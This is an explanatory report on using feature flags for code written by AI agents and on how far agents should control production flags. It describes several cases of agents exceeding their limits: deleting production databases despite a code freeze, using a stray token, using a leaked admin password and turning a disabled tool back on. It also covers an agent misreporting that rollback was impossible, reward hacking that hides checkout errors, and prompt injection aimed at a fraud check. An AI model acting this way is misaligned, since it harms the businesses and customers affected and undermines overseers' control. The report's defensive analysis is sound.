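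Østhus supports his case with Google's and Cloudflare's statements after their 2025 outages, and with GitHub's report that it added a kill switch to a caching system after outages in March 2026. These statements show what engineers wanted after the outages, but they don't show that a flag ended one. Google's red button is better evidence because it did disable the faulty code. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 is evidence against his case, because it began when staff used a kill switch. Østhus does not link any of his three examples to agent-written code.

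A company could answer much of this question by randomly choosing which of its agents' changes get flags, then comparing the harm to customers and the hours engineers spent with and without them.

### Small deployments and gradual versions

Two other methods limit the harm from a bad change without adding a branch to the code. With small deployments, the shop deploys one change at a time, watches the error rate and automatically reinstalls the previous version if errors rise. With a gradual deployment, often called a canary release, the shop runs the new version on a few servers and sends most customers to the old version until the new one has been shown to work.

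| Method | What going back removes | Can it contain a bad library upgrade? | Clean-up in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Only the guarded behavior | Usually not | Remove the flag and one branch |
| Small deployment | The last change | Yes, after it has reached everyone | None |
| Gradual deployment | Every change in the new version | Yes, while it is on a few servers | None |

Small deployments avoid the problem Casalboni describes, where a rollback also removes eleven good changes, because each deployment contains only one change. In DORA's survey, small batches of work were also associated with better product performance and less friction in AI-assisted teams, though with slightly smaller gains in individual effectiveness.

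If the shop watches each deployment for 10 minutes before starting the next, it can deploy at most 144 times a day. If its agents merge 300 changes a day, it has to average more than two changes per deployment. Flags don't have this limit, because many flagged changes can be rolled out at 5% at the same time.

ZenML's *Feature Flags as LLMOps Infrastructure for Agentic Development Teams* (2026) describes another option, which came up in a discussion between two developers of AI tools. Each experiment would run as its own deployment on top of the main version, and all experiments together might get 10% of traffic. Redeploying the main version would remove them all, so nobody would have to hunt for forgotten flags. The idea is appealing for a very large site, but a smaller one would get little data from each experiment. With 20 experiments, each would get 0.5% of traffic, which is only five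 orders a day for a shop that takes 1,000.

A sensible default is to deploy everything gradually, since that also protects against faults in code that no flag controls, and to add flags where they offer a benefit that gradual deployment doesn't.

### Three changes and a rule for choosing

Flags offer something more if

chance of a fault × harm the flag would prevent > cost of adding, testing and removing it

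The harm a flag prevents depends on how many customers the change reaches and whether the flag can isolate the change from everything else. Only harm that gradual deployment would not already prevent should count.

| | Text correction | New payment path | Library upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Very low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Exposure | Anyone who reads the text | Every order | The whole program |
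| Separable? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Cost of later removal | More than the correction itself | Small beside the possible loss | No flag to remove |
| Choice | Ordinary deployment | Flag, starting at 5% | Gradual deployment by itself |

Suppose an agent corrects a misspelled button label for a shop, and putting the change behind a flag takes two hours of work, or $200. If the correction has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 of trouble, the flag prevents at most 10 cents of expected harm, so it isn't worth adding. Changes to the shop's promises need more care. If an agent changes the returns period from 30 days to 60, switching a flag off later won't release the shop from what it told customers, so a person should check the wording first.

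The payment path is different because some faults take days to show. Suppose the new code calculates tax wrongly, and the shop finds out two days later when its accountant compares the totals. A gradual deployment normally reaches everyone within an hour or so, so 2,000 orders would go through the faulty code over the two days. A flag held at 5% would reduce that to 100. At $10 to correct each order, the flag would save $19,000, so it is worth adding if the chance of such a fault is above about 1%. The shop could instead hold the whole new version at 5% for two days, but that would also delay every other change in it.

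A library upgrade could do as much damage, but a flag would prevent almost none of it, because the code on both sides of the flag normally uses the same library. The shop should deploy the upgrade separately from other changes, to one server first, and keep the previous build ready. If an agent includes the upgrade in its payment change, the reviewer should ask for the two to be submitted separately.

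The chance of a fault is hard to estimate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits (saved steps) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. But overall, changes that needed a fix looked nearly the same at merge time as those that didn't, so what a change affects is probably a better guide than how it looks. Casalboni suggests flags for calls to outside services, new database queries, background jobs, permission checks, code that writes data and code where a delay would slow the whole product.

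His simpler rule, that any code no person has read line by line gets a kill switch, is less useful. It would require a kill switch for an unread spelling correction but not for payment code that a reviewer had read and misunderstood. His list also needs an exception for security fixes, because if an agent fixes a vulnerability in a permission check, switching the flag off brings the vulnerability back.

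### Reviewing an agent's flagged change

The reviewer should first look for anything that changes the old behavior while the flag is off. In this example, the flag appears to guard the new checkout:

```diff
+ order.total = applyDiscounts(order);
+ if (useNew) {
+   return newCheckout(order);
+ }
  return standardCheckout(order);
```

The first added line runs for every customer, whether the flag is on or off, so it may change what the old checkout charges. Moving the line inside the `if` would fix this.

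The change needs tests with the flag on and with it off. With the flag off, the existing tests for the old checkout should pass without edits. If the agent edited any of them, the reviewer should find out why, because the agent may have changed a test to make faulty code pass.

Each flag should control one decision. If one flag turns on both a new payment path and a new confirmation email, operators can't stop a faulty email without also turning off the payment path. Splitting the payment path across three flags is just as bad, since someone could turn on only part of it.

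The reviewer should also check that turning the flag off disables the new behavior. In Casalboni's sample code, turning the flag on disables it, the reverse of what Hodgson advises. With a fallback value of `false`, a server that starts while the flag service is down would then run the new code, which is the wrong choice for an unproven payment path.

A flag needs an expiry date and an owner who has agreed to remove it. An agent can suggest both, but it may copy a plausible team name from elsewhere in the code, so the reviewer should confirm that the team has agreed before approving the change.

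## What can agents already do to production flags?

Agents can already create flags, switch them on or off in production and change which customers get a feature. With some flag services they can also delete flags. What an agent can do depends mostly on its credential, because the service usually treats the agent's requests as coming from the person or account that owns the credential.

### MCP servers, command lines and APIs

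An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs, and the model chooses among them. An agent that can run terminal commands can instead use a flag company's command-line program or send requests straight to the company's API. AprovanLabs' *Enable a feature flag in an environment* documents a Datadog API request that turns on a flag in a given environment, which is a separate set of live values, such as those for development, staging or production.

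MCP servers tend to offer fewer operations than the API behind them. According to Flagsmith's *We Built Our Own MCP Server for Engineers & Release Managers*, the company's API has more than 500 endpoints, but its MCP server exposes only the tools that a given role needs. ZenML's *Building a Production-Ready MCP Server for AI Agents to Manage Feature Flags* (2025) reports that DevCycle, another flag company, adapted its command-line program into an MCP server and questioned whether anyone would want an agent to delete a whole project. A shorter list of tools makes the model less likely to pick the wrong one, but an agent that also has a terminal and an API key can still call the missing operations directly.

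### From a tool call to a changed checkout

Suppose a shop uses Unleash, and an engineer asks an agent to turn off the new checkout in production. Glama's *toggle_flag_environment*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, lists the inputs for the relevant Unleash tool. The agent's call would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "toggle_flag_environment",
  "arguments": {
    "projectId": "shop",
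    "featureName": "new-checkout",
    "environment": "production",
    "enabled": false
  }
}
```

1. The model writes the call, which has no effect until the agent's program acts on it.
2. The agent's program may show the call to the engineer and wait for a click.
3. The program sends the call to the MCP server with an access token.
4. The MCP server passes the change to Unleash's API, using the permissions of the user or service account behind the token.
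5. If production requires change requests, Unleash says the MCP server submits one instead of making the change. Otherwise Unleash stores the new value.
6. The shop's servers receive the value, and new orders take the old checkout.

A success message after step 5 means only that Unleash has stored the value. The shop's servers may not have received it yet, so an agent that checks the payment failures a second later may wrongly conclude that the flag made no difference.

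A separate tool, Glama's *set_flag_rollout*, sets the rollout percentage "without enabling the flag", according to its description. This is harmless if the flag is off, but if the flag is already on at 5%, changing the percentage to 100 releases the feature to everyone. Guarding only the on/off tool would not prevent this.

### Five products compared

The table below draws mainly on Datadog's list of tools, ConfigCat's *MCP Server*, Flagsmith's *MCP Server* and similar documentation from LaunchDarkly and Unleash.

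| Service | Read | Create | Change live value | Change targeting | Archive or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unclear for production | Yes | No tool listed |
| ConfigCat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete |
| Flagsmith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Parts of a flag only |
| LaunchDarkly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete, in the local version |
| Unleash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly archive |

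Glama's *ConfigCat MCP Server* confirms that ConfigCat's tools can delete flags. Pkgstats, a directory of software packages, lists a delete operation for the LaunchDarkly server that runs on a developer's machine. Flagsmith's tools can delete a flag's variants and its rules for particular groups of users, but not the flag itself. Unleash says its server can manage a flag's life cycle, which may include archiving.

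Datadog's documentation contradicts itself about whether agents can change flags in production. *Feature Flags MCP Server* states that the tool for updating a flag cannot modify production environments, but Datadog's tool list gives "Roll out flag `new-checkout-flow` to 50% of users in production" as an example prompt for the same tool. A team can check by trying the tool on a harmless flag in production.

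Flagsmith's core tools, which can change live values, come with every installation. Datadog leaves its flag tools off until someone adds them to the address that the agent connects to. However, agents that customers build inside Datadog automatically get full access to the tools on its MCP server. An administrator can restrict these agents to a list of allowed tools, but an empty list permits every tool rather than none.

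Some tools affect flags indirectly. Flagsmith lets agents edit a segment, which is a saved group of users such as "customers in Canada", and the change affects every flag that uses that segment. Keeping an agent away from production flags also achieves little if the agent can give someone else access to them. Flagsmith's tools can invite people to the organization with a chosen role, and ConfigCat's example prompts include one for inviting a colleague as an administrator.

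### An agent with an engineer's login

ConfigCat's MCP server uses the permissions of whoever signs in. Suppose an engineer who can change every flag in the shop connects an agent to look for stale ones. The task needs only read access, but the agent can also switch off payments in production. It keeps that access after the task, because ConfigCat asks the engineer to sign in again only after 14 days without use. Unleash's browser login creates a token that lasts 24 hours, according to the instructions on Glama.

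Datadog users need two permissions to change a resource through MCP, one for MCP writes in general and one for that type of resource. Users with the Standard Role have the MCP permission by default, so those who can change flags can usually do it through an agent too. Administrators can turn off MCP write access for the whole organization.

Ordinary misunderstandings do more damage when an agent has a broad credential. ConfigCat and LaunchDarkly both suggest asking an agent to turn a flag on "in all environments", which includes production. An engineer who copies that prompt to try out the tool could release an unfinished feature.

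It also makes the agent more useful to an attacker. Datadog warns that some tools return text that outsiders can write, such as form responses, and that an agent may mistake it for instructions. A message submitted through the shop's contact form could tell the agent to turn off the fraud check. If the agent obeyed, the flag service would treat the request as a valid one from an engineer who is allowed to make that change.

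A safer choice is to give the agent a separate account with only the permissions its task needs. ConfigCat suggests creating a read-only user, and Datadog recommends a service account with restricted keys. Datadog's *Permissions and Access Control for Feature Flags* also describes access levels for individual flags, including "contributor", which allows proposing a change but not approving it. That level would suit an agent that drafts rollouts. Flagsmith's option for automated jobs is broader, since the API key belongs to the whole organization.

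### How secure are MCP servers?

Unleash's *Using MCP to Control Your Feature Flags* cites an audit of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning, where a tool manipulates the model into harmful actions, in 5.5%. The original study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected 1,899 servers but kept only the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars for scanning. A standard code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of those (7.2%), most commonly exposed passwords and keys.

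The 5.5% tool poisoning figure represents four of 73 servers. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The scanner checked tool descriptions but not the underlying code, so it could have missed some cases.

Neither figure is strong evidence about the flag companies' own servers. Hasan and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the official servers that companies maintain for their own products, but they used only the standard scanner for this comparison. A more likely danger is that an engineer connects the same agent to a flag service and to an unrelated server of unknown quality. A poisoned tool on the unrelated server could then cause the agent to misuse the flag service.

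The study's servers date from March 2025, but newer studies also found security problems. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including ways to run unauthorized database commands. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the count doesn't give the share of servers affected. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found mostly ordinary weaknesses but also structural instability, which is a reason to recheck a server after approving it. Directory badges are a poor substitute for checking. In TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers, verified servers had nearly as many security issues on average as unverified ones.

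### Confirmations and enforced permissions

LaunchDarkly and ConfigCat tell users that they typically have to click "Run tool" before the agent's call runs. The click happens in the agent's program, and the flag service cannot detect whether anyone read the request. Some setups skip this step. Hasan and colleagues found an MCP server for a game-development tool that its developers had configured to approve sensitive operations automatically.

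Other confirmations are part of the tool call. LaunchDarkly's hosted server deletes an alert only if the call includes `confirm=true`. This may prevent an accidental deletion, but the model fills in the value itself, so it is not evidence that a person agreed. Datadog uses a stronger method for its governance tools, though not for its flag tools. The first call returns a description of the exact change, and the tool proceeds only after the user approves that text. If any value in the request changes, the user has to approve the request again.

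A permission or approval rule in the flag service is different because it should apply however the request arrives:

| Check | Where it happens | Does it stop a direct API call with the same credential? |
|---|---|---|
| "Run tool" click | Agent's program | No |
| `confirm=true` | MCP tool call | No |
| Role or access level | Flag service | Yes |
| Second user's approval | Flag service | Yes, unless the credential can override it |

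Datadog's *Feature Flags Approvals* explains how a team can require approvals in an environment it has marked as production. Another user with write access must then approve any change that affects how the application behaves, such as turning a flag on or off, changing its targeting or archiving it. Reviewers see the old and new settings side by side.

This protection has gaps. A special permission lets some users bypass approvals, and an agent that signs in as one of them may be able to do the same. Datadog requires approval from a second user, but that user can be another agent. If two employees each run an agent under their own login, one agent could propose a change and the other approve it without a person reading it. An approved change can also wait indefinitely before someone applies it, and by then the conditions that made it safe may no longer hold.

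Approvals can also cost extra. LaunchDarkly lets only enterprise customers require them for particular environments, and Flagsmith includes its change-request tools only in paid or enterprise versions. ConfigCat also has an approval process, which Kisfaludi describes in *Introducing Approval Flow & Scheduled Changes for Feature Flags*.

### Who changed the flag?

Each time someone changes a flag's status, rollout or targeting, Datadog records the flag, the environment, the user, and the old and new values. The old values make the change easier to reverse.

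The name in the record may mislead engineers, though. MintMCP, which makes software for managing MCP connections, notes that when each person connects with their own login, Datadog's audit log records the agent's actions under that person's name. If the log shows that an engineer turned off the fraud check at 3 a.m., colleagues may not be able to tell whether the engineer or an agent did it. Giving each agent its own service account solves this, provided the team also records who started the agent and what they asked it to do.

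### Automatic rollback without an agent

Ordinary software can also turn off a flag without any AI model. People choose a metric and a threshold in advance, and the software turns the flag off when the metric crosses the threshold. Datadog sells this as "circuit breakers" that trigger a rollback when they detect a problem. The software follows the same rule every time and needs permission to change only that flag.

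The hard part is choosing the threshold. Suppose the new checkout handles 100 payments every five minutes, and 1% of payments normally fail for harmless reasons such as expired cards. The shop decides to turn the flag off if at least four of the 100 fail. With nothing wrong, the chance of reaching that threshold in one five-minute period is

1 − (0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185 + 0.061) = 0.018

The numbers in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three failures. A 1.8% chance seems small, but a day has 288 five-minute periods, so the rule would turn off a healthy checkout about five times a day. Stricter rules reduce false alarms but take longer to catch a real fault:

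| Rule | False alarms | Average time to catch a 3% failure rate | Average time to catch a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 100 | 5 a day | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 4 in 100, twice in a row | 1 every 10 days | 54 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 7 in 100 | 1 every 7 weeks | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last rule reliably catches a severe fault but often misses one that only triples the failure rate. The shop could use it for quick shutdowns and send a person an alert when four payments fail. These figures assume that payments fail independently, but they often don't. If the payment company has an outage, failures will rise in both checkouts, and turning off the new one won't help. Comparing the new checkout's failure rate with the old one's over the same five minutes avoids most false alarms of this kind.

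The rule would also miss a checkout that charges customers twice, because every payment counts as a success.

After the software turns a flag off, the flag should stay off until a person turns it back on. The failure rate will return to normal once customers are back on the old checkout, and the software might otherwise treat that as a sign that the new one is safe to try again.

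## Should agents be allowed to create, flip or delete production flags?

Agents can reasonably create production flags that are off, try them on staff accounts and switch off recent release flags. A person should approve any change that exposes more customers to a feature. Agents should have no control over flags that guard safety checks or limit the agents themselves. Few studies have measured how well agents operate flags, so these recommendations rely mostly on tests of related work, such as repairing failed services.

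### Three positions

Cloudflare wants agents to run their own rollouts. In the workflow from its April 2026 announcement of Flagship, the agent tests its own flag on a small group, widens the rollout if the metrics look good and switches the flag off if something breaks. Cloudflare says people "set the boundaries, and the flag controls the blast radius", meaning how much a fault can affect. They do not approve each step. The announcement gives no example of a boundary, though a maximum rollout percentage would be an obvious one.

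Unleash calls autonomous access to live settings "a terrible idea". It wants companies to limit agents to development work and cleaning up old flags until the industry fixes security weaknesses in MCP. Its main worry is that an attacker could hide instructions in a log file or support ticket that the agent reads. Unleash cites research in which attacks succeeded 23 to 41% more often through MCP than through other connections, but it doesn't give the baseline. If 10% of attacks succeeded through other connections, 12 to 14% would succeed through MCP. Even so, the worry is reasonable for an agent with a broad credential.

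FeatBit's *How to Use an MCP Server for Feature Flag Operations* takes a middle course. It lets an agent read flags and prepare changes, but requires a person's approval before the agent creates, toggles or archives a flag or changes a rollout. A team would start by giving the agent read-only access, then allow changes in staging in the second week, drafts of production changes in the third, and a few production operations in the fourth. FeatBit's *Feature Flag Operations in the IDE* lists things an agent should never do unattended, such as widening a production rollout or reusing an old flag's name. It also requires approval to enable or disable a production kill switch, so an agent that detects a dangerous fault would have to wait for a person.

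Cloudflare, Unleash and FeatBit all sell flag services, and each company's advice suits its products. Cloudflare also hosts the code that agents would deploy, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Flagship* describes Flagship as an alternative to other flag companies for customers already on Cloudflare. Unleash recommends clean-up work that its own tools support, and FeatBit promotes its MCP server as the way to make approved changes. Flagsmith, which also sells flag services, expects agents to handle a flag's whole life and file change requests for rollouts. None of the four supports its position with results from agents operating real flags.

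### Six operations on a production flag

The companies often discuss "managing flags" as one activity, but the risks vary a lot between operations:

| Operation | Can it widen harm? | Can someone reverse it? | Who would notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a flag that is off | Rarely | Yes | Usually nobody |
| Enable it for a test group | Mostly within the group | The flag, but not saved data or emails | Staff, if they are the group |
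| Widen the rollout | Yes | The flag, but not saved data or emails | Customers and monitoring |
| Switch it off | Sometimes | Usually within a minute | People who use the feature |
| Edit targeting | Yes, even at the same percentage | Yes, if the old rules are on record | Often nobody at first |
| Delete its record | Yes, if programs still read it | Only by rebuilding it | Customers, with no flag left to inspect |

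Creating a flag that is off is harmless only if no running code uses its name. Suppose someone deleted a flag's record last year, and an old version of the shop's app has used the fallback value `true` ever since. If an agent creates a flag with that name and leaves it off, the app will receive `false` and the flag's feature will disappear. This is another reason to block the reuse of old names.

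The first test group should be staff. Cloudflare's "small test cohort" could also mean 1% of customers, who haven't agreed to test anything and may not report a fault. Even a staff test can affect customers if a trial order reserves the last item in stock, so test accounts need test products too.

Widening a rollout puts more people at risk, and an agent can do it faster than evidence accumulates. If the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, a 5% rollout sends 50 of them through the new checkout. After a day without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. An agent that sees perfect metrics after an hour has seen about two orders. A limit of "no more than 25%" wouldn't stop the agent from widening the rollout too early, so people should also set a minimum number of orders for each step.

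Editing targeting rules deserves caution because a rule that works when it is written can fail a week later. Appfarm's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a rule meant to turn on a feature based on the software version in each customer environment. The rule checked the wrong version number, one that rose with the weekly automatic upgrades of customers' development environments. The feature therefore followed Appfarm's release schedule instead of turning on when customers chose to deploy. An engineer looking for a recent flag change after such an incident might find none.

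Archiving a flag avoids the problems that deletion causes, so there is rarely a reason to let an agent delete a record.

### Whether "off" is safe

A simpler rule would let agents switch any flag off but never on. This works well for the shop's new checkout, which serves only 5% of customers. The old checkout still serves the other 95% and can read orders the new one saved, and a mistaken flip only delays the release. Waiting for a person could do more harm than a few false alarms.

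The rule fails when other things depend on the feature. Google's Compute Engine outage and Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 both began when someone turned off something that they thought was safe to disable or hadn't meant to disable. The rule also fails for safety checks, because turning them off reduces protection. If a fraud check normally stops ten stolen cards a day, each used for a $200 order, turning it off costs the shop about $2,000 a day. Failed payments would probably also fall, so an agent watching only that number would conclude that the flip had worked.

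Off can be unsafe for release flags too, if the old path has gone unused for months or the flag guards a security fix.

An agent can't reliably distinguish these cases by a flag's name. When creating a flag, its owner should decide whether an agent may switch it off, and that permission should end when the rollout reaches 100%. The owner should also confirm that tests pass with the flag off and that the old code can read data written by the new code.

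Flips that are harmless on their own can do damage together. If an outage at a shop's payment company causes failures in both the old and new checkouts, an agent may switch off the new checkout, see no improvement, and keep trying other flags. After ten flips, the shop has lost ten features and still can't take payments. Limiting the agent to one flag per incident would prevent this, and a flip that doesn't fix the problem is a good reason to call an engineer.

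### Agents, preset rules and engineers in an incident

The main argument for letting agents act without approval is speed. At Google and Cloudflare, people took much longer to understand a fault or reach the controls than the controls took to work. An agent can start investigating as soon as an alert arrives.

Recent tests support the claim about speed but are less encouraging about accuracy. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks, with an hour to repair faults in realistic business applications. The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its attempts. To pass, an agent had to restore the service, make the repair last and change nothing outside the allowed scope.

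Many failures came after the agent had applied the right fix. Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but passed only 59% of those. Some stopped while the service was still failing, and others made a further change that broke a safety rule. In 448 of the 3,000 total attempts (15%), agents changed a setting they weren't permitted to change. Raising the models' reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the pass rate by less than five percentage points.

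Diagnosis by itself is also hard. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026), the leading models scored below 50% at finding the causes of failures in Kubernetes systems. Traversal, a company that sells incident tools, reports in its summary of *ORCA-Bench* that the best models scored 25% on a different set of incidents. In *SREGym* (2026), agents given one incident at a time correctly diagnosed 39 to 73% and fixed 57 to 79%, depending on the agent and model. The higher figures for fixing suggest that agents can sometimes repair a fault without fully understanding it, for instance by undoing a recent change. This is encouraging for flags, because switching one off is a fix of this kind.

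A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to the right repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used 302 incidents from an online shop built for testing. Even when systems identified both the faulty component and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair in 39.5 to 62.0% of cases. For example, they might restart a service when the fault was in the rule that sent traffic to it. An agent that can only switch flags off can make fewer kinds of mistakes, but it can still choose the wrong flag.

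The closest comparison between agents and preset rules comes from Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*. They injected about 60 faults into a running system over an hour and tested several AI agents alongside a "runbook", a program without AI that matched each type of alert to a fixed action such as a restart or rollback. These are four of the results:

| Method | Median time to detect | Causes found | Faults repaired | Actions outside the incident's scope | User disruption compared with doing nothing |
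|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 167 s | 36% | 2.4% | 3% | 111% |
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 188 s | 49% | 1.7% | 1% | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 203 s | 14% | 2.3% | 10% | 86% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 163 s | 13% | 0% | 35% | 101% |

The agents were no faster than the runbook at noticing faults, and neither approach repaired many. The runbook left users worse off than if nobody had acted, so a predictable, fixed rule can still do harm. However, the test was extremely demanding, with about six faults active at once, each lasting only 4 to 12 minutes. The researchers also chose models that kept each run under $8. The agents could set flags, but only 10 of the 700 faults in the catalog were defects that a flag had turned on. The results are therefore better evidence about general repairs under pressure than about switching off a known release flag.

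Applying a rule tied to one flag is much easier than following that runbook, because people have already decided which metric should trigger which flip. LaunchDarkly gives an example from its own website, where an engineer put a seemingly harmless clean-up behind a flag. The company's software exposed the change to a growing share of users while monitoring errors. It switched the flag off after 13 of 243 users with the new code had errors, compared with none of 250 users with the old code. If the new code had made no difference, the chance of all 13 falling in the first group would have been about one in 12,000. The software could therefore identify the flag as the probable cause without diagnosing the fault.

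Engineers are slower to start but seem to make safer repairs. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Databases are a specialized field, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. No published test appears to compare an agent, a preset rule and an on-call engineer on the same faulty flag.

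Suppose a shop handles 400 payments a minute and sends 5% of them, or 20, through a new checkout. If the checkout's failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, 1.8 more payments fail each minute. An agent that acts 20 minutes sooner than an engineer saves 36 payments. If the agent instead mistakenly stops all payments for ten minutes, 4,000 fail. By this rough calculation, an agent with broad access saves more payments than it loses only if it makes that mistake in fewer than about one incident in 110.

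An agent whose credential can only switch off the new checkout can't make that mistake. But a preset rule could then switch it off just as quickly. An agent would be more useful for faults that no threshold covers, such as double charges. It could notice several complaints, check that those customers all had the new checkout, and switch it off.

Google's *AI in SRE* predicts that AI will take over routine repairs and that engineers will spend their time setting strict limits for it. The paper calls attempts to preserve manual repair skills that don't scale "counterproductive". Giving agents narrow permission to switch off release flags fits that view, but current results don't support giving them general control during an incident.

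### One agent as author, judge and operator

In Cloudflare's workflow, the agent that writes the code also observes the results and decides whether to widen the rollout. If it has misunderstood the task, it will probably make the same mistake when choosing what to measure. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a shop's prices include tax may write a checkout that doesn't add tax, then measure only whether payments succeed.

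The agent may also learn to satisfy the measurement instead of doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Told that the rollout will widen if fewer than 1% of checkouts return an error, it could write this:

```js
try {
  return await newCheckout(order);
} catch (error) {
  return { status: "ok" };   // hides the failure
}
```

The error rate would be zero, and some customers would never receive their orders.

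*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested similar behavior with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that only cheating code could pass it. Agents were instructed not to cheat and to report tasks they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an agent without teammates was much more likely to cheat when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A rollout rule that the agent knows in advance might have a similar effect.

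A second agent that reviews the first one's work can block a bad change and still leave other agents with an example to copy. Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it used the same model as the agents it reviewed. But each cheat then went into a record that another agent could read, nearly always with a note that the reviewer had rejected it. Of those 172 other agents, 59 cheated. The shop should let the reviewer stop a rollout, and it should keep rejected attempts out of the notes that its coding agents share.

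These results may not apply to every model. Most of the experiments used a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The reviewer also had to spot code written to fool a test, which is easier than noticing that nobody is measuring tax during a rollout.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the checkout, a person could choose a measurement that the coding agent can't change, such as the difference between the orders marked as paid and the payment company's records. That would reveal both the hidden errors and double charges. A second agent could check this difference every hour, while the flag's owner decides whether to release the change to more customers. DoorDash divides flag removal similarly. An engineer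 confirms which behavior to keep before agents edit the code.

### Two agents that deleted production databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry, had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent then said that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and that Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now describes a read-only copy that lets the agent view production data.

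In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was working on a staging system when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the production database. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

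A mistaken flag change is usually much easier to reverse than a deleted database, so neither case shows that a flipped flag would be a disaster. But the causes also apply to flags, because in both cases the agent had access that its task didn't require, and instructions failed to prevent the damage. Replit's agent also made a false statement about rollback, so teams shouldn't rely on an agent's opinion of whether a change is reversible. Abdelwahab's advice to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast suits flags well. Switching off a release flag should be quick, and deleting its record should take days.

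*Incident Report*, by murphycrews, describes a smaller incident, more like a flag change, in which Railway's own agent misdiagnosed a service that wouldn't start, replaced its working storage credentials and deployed the result without asking. The agent then asked the user for the original credentials. This is one user's account, but it shows why a system that lets agents change settings should save the old values automatically.

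Vague requests make agents more likely to make the wrong change. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on routine operations tasks, varying how clearly the instructions named the action and its target. In 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Agents were barely more cautious when the task indicated that a mistake could affect shared or production systems. "Turn off the old checkout flag" is vague if the shop has three flags with "checkout" in their names. Before acting, the agent should have to name the exact flag and environment, and the flag service should reject the change if the task doesn't cover that flag.

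Human approval helps less if people approve almost everything. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves requests all day may miss a harmful one, which is a reason to require approval only for changes that could do real harm.

### Flags that limit the agent's own permissions

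A flag can't limit an agent that can change it. Suppose the shop has switched off its support agent's refund tool. A customer asks for a refund, and the agent gets the message "This tool is switched off". If the agent can also change flags, it may turn refunds back on just to help the customer, without being malicious or under attack.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found something similar with AI models of at most 35 billion parameters. They left an administrator's password in a database table that the agents could read. Agents with restricted access used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request, but one model saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. These rates may not apply to the larger models that companies would use in production.

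The shop should keep flags for its agents' tools, spending limits and monitoring in a separate project, with credentials that no agent can reach. An agent could still be allowed to switch off one of its own tools if it detects a problem, provided only a person can switch the tool back on. But it shouldn't be able to switch off its activity log or any tool that passes a customer to a human.

The code that reads these flags needs protection too, because a coding agent could remove the check from `runTool` while tidying the file, and the flag would then have no effect. A person should review every change to that code. In the AI Engineer talk on agent flags, Sachin Gupta cites rules on money laundering and financial reporting as reasons to restrict what agents can reach, but even a well-protected flag doesn't guarantee legal compliance.

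### A permission table for one team

In this example, a shop has six engineers, one of whom is always on call. A coding agent builds features and an incident agent investigates alerts, each with its own account. The table covers only production, since both agents can change ordinary flags freely in development.

| Operation | Coding agent | Incident agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read flags and their history | Yes | Yes | Both need to know the current state |
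| Create a flag that is off | Yes, with a new name | No | New code needs it, but an incident doesn't |
| Enable a flag for staff accounts | Yes, on flags it created | No | Staff can report faults before customers see them |
| Expose a first group of customers, or widen it | Proposes | No | The owner checks a metric the agent didn't choose |
| Switch off a release flag | If the owner allows it | If the owner allows it | Speed helps, and the old path is still in use |
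| Switch a flag back on | Proposes | Proposes | The fault may still be there |
| Edit targeting or a saved user group | Proposes | No | Mistakes are hard to see |
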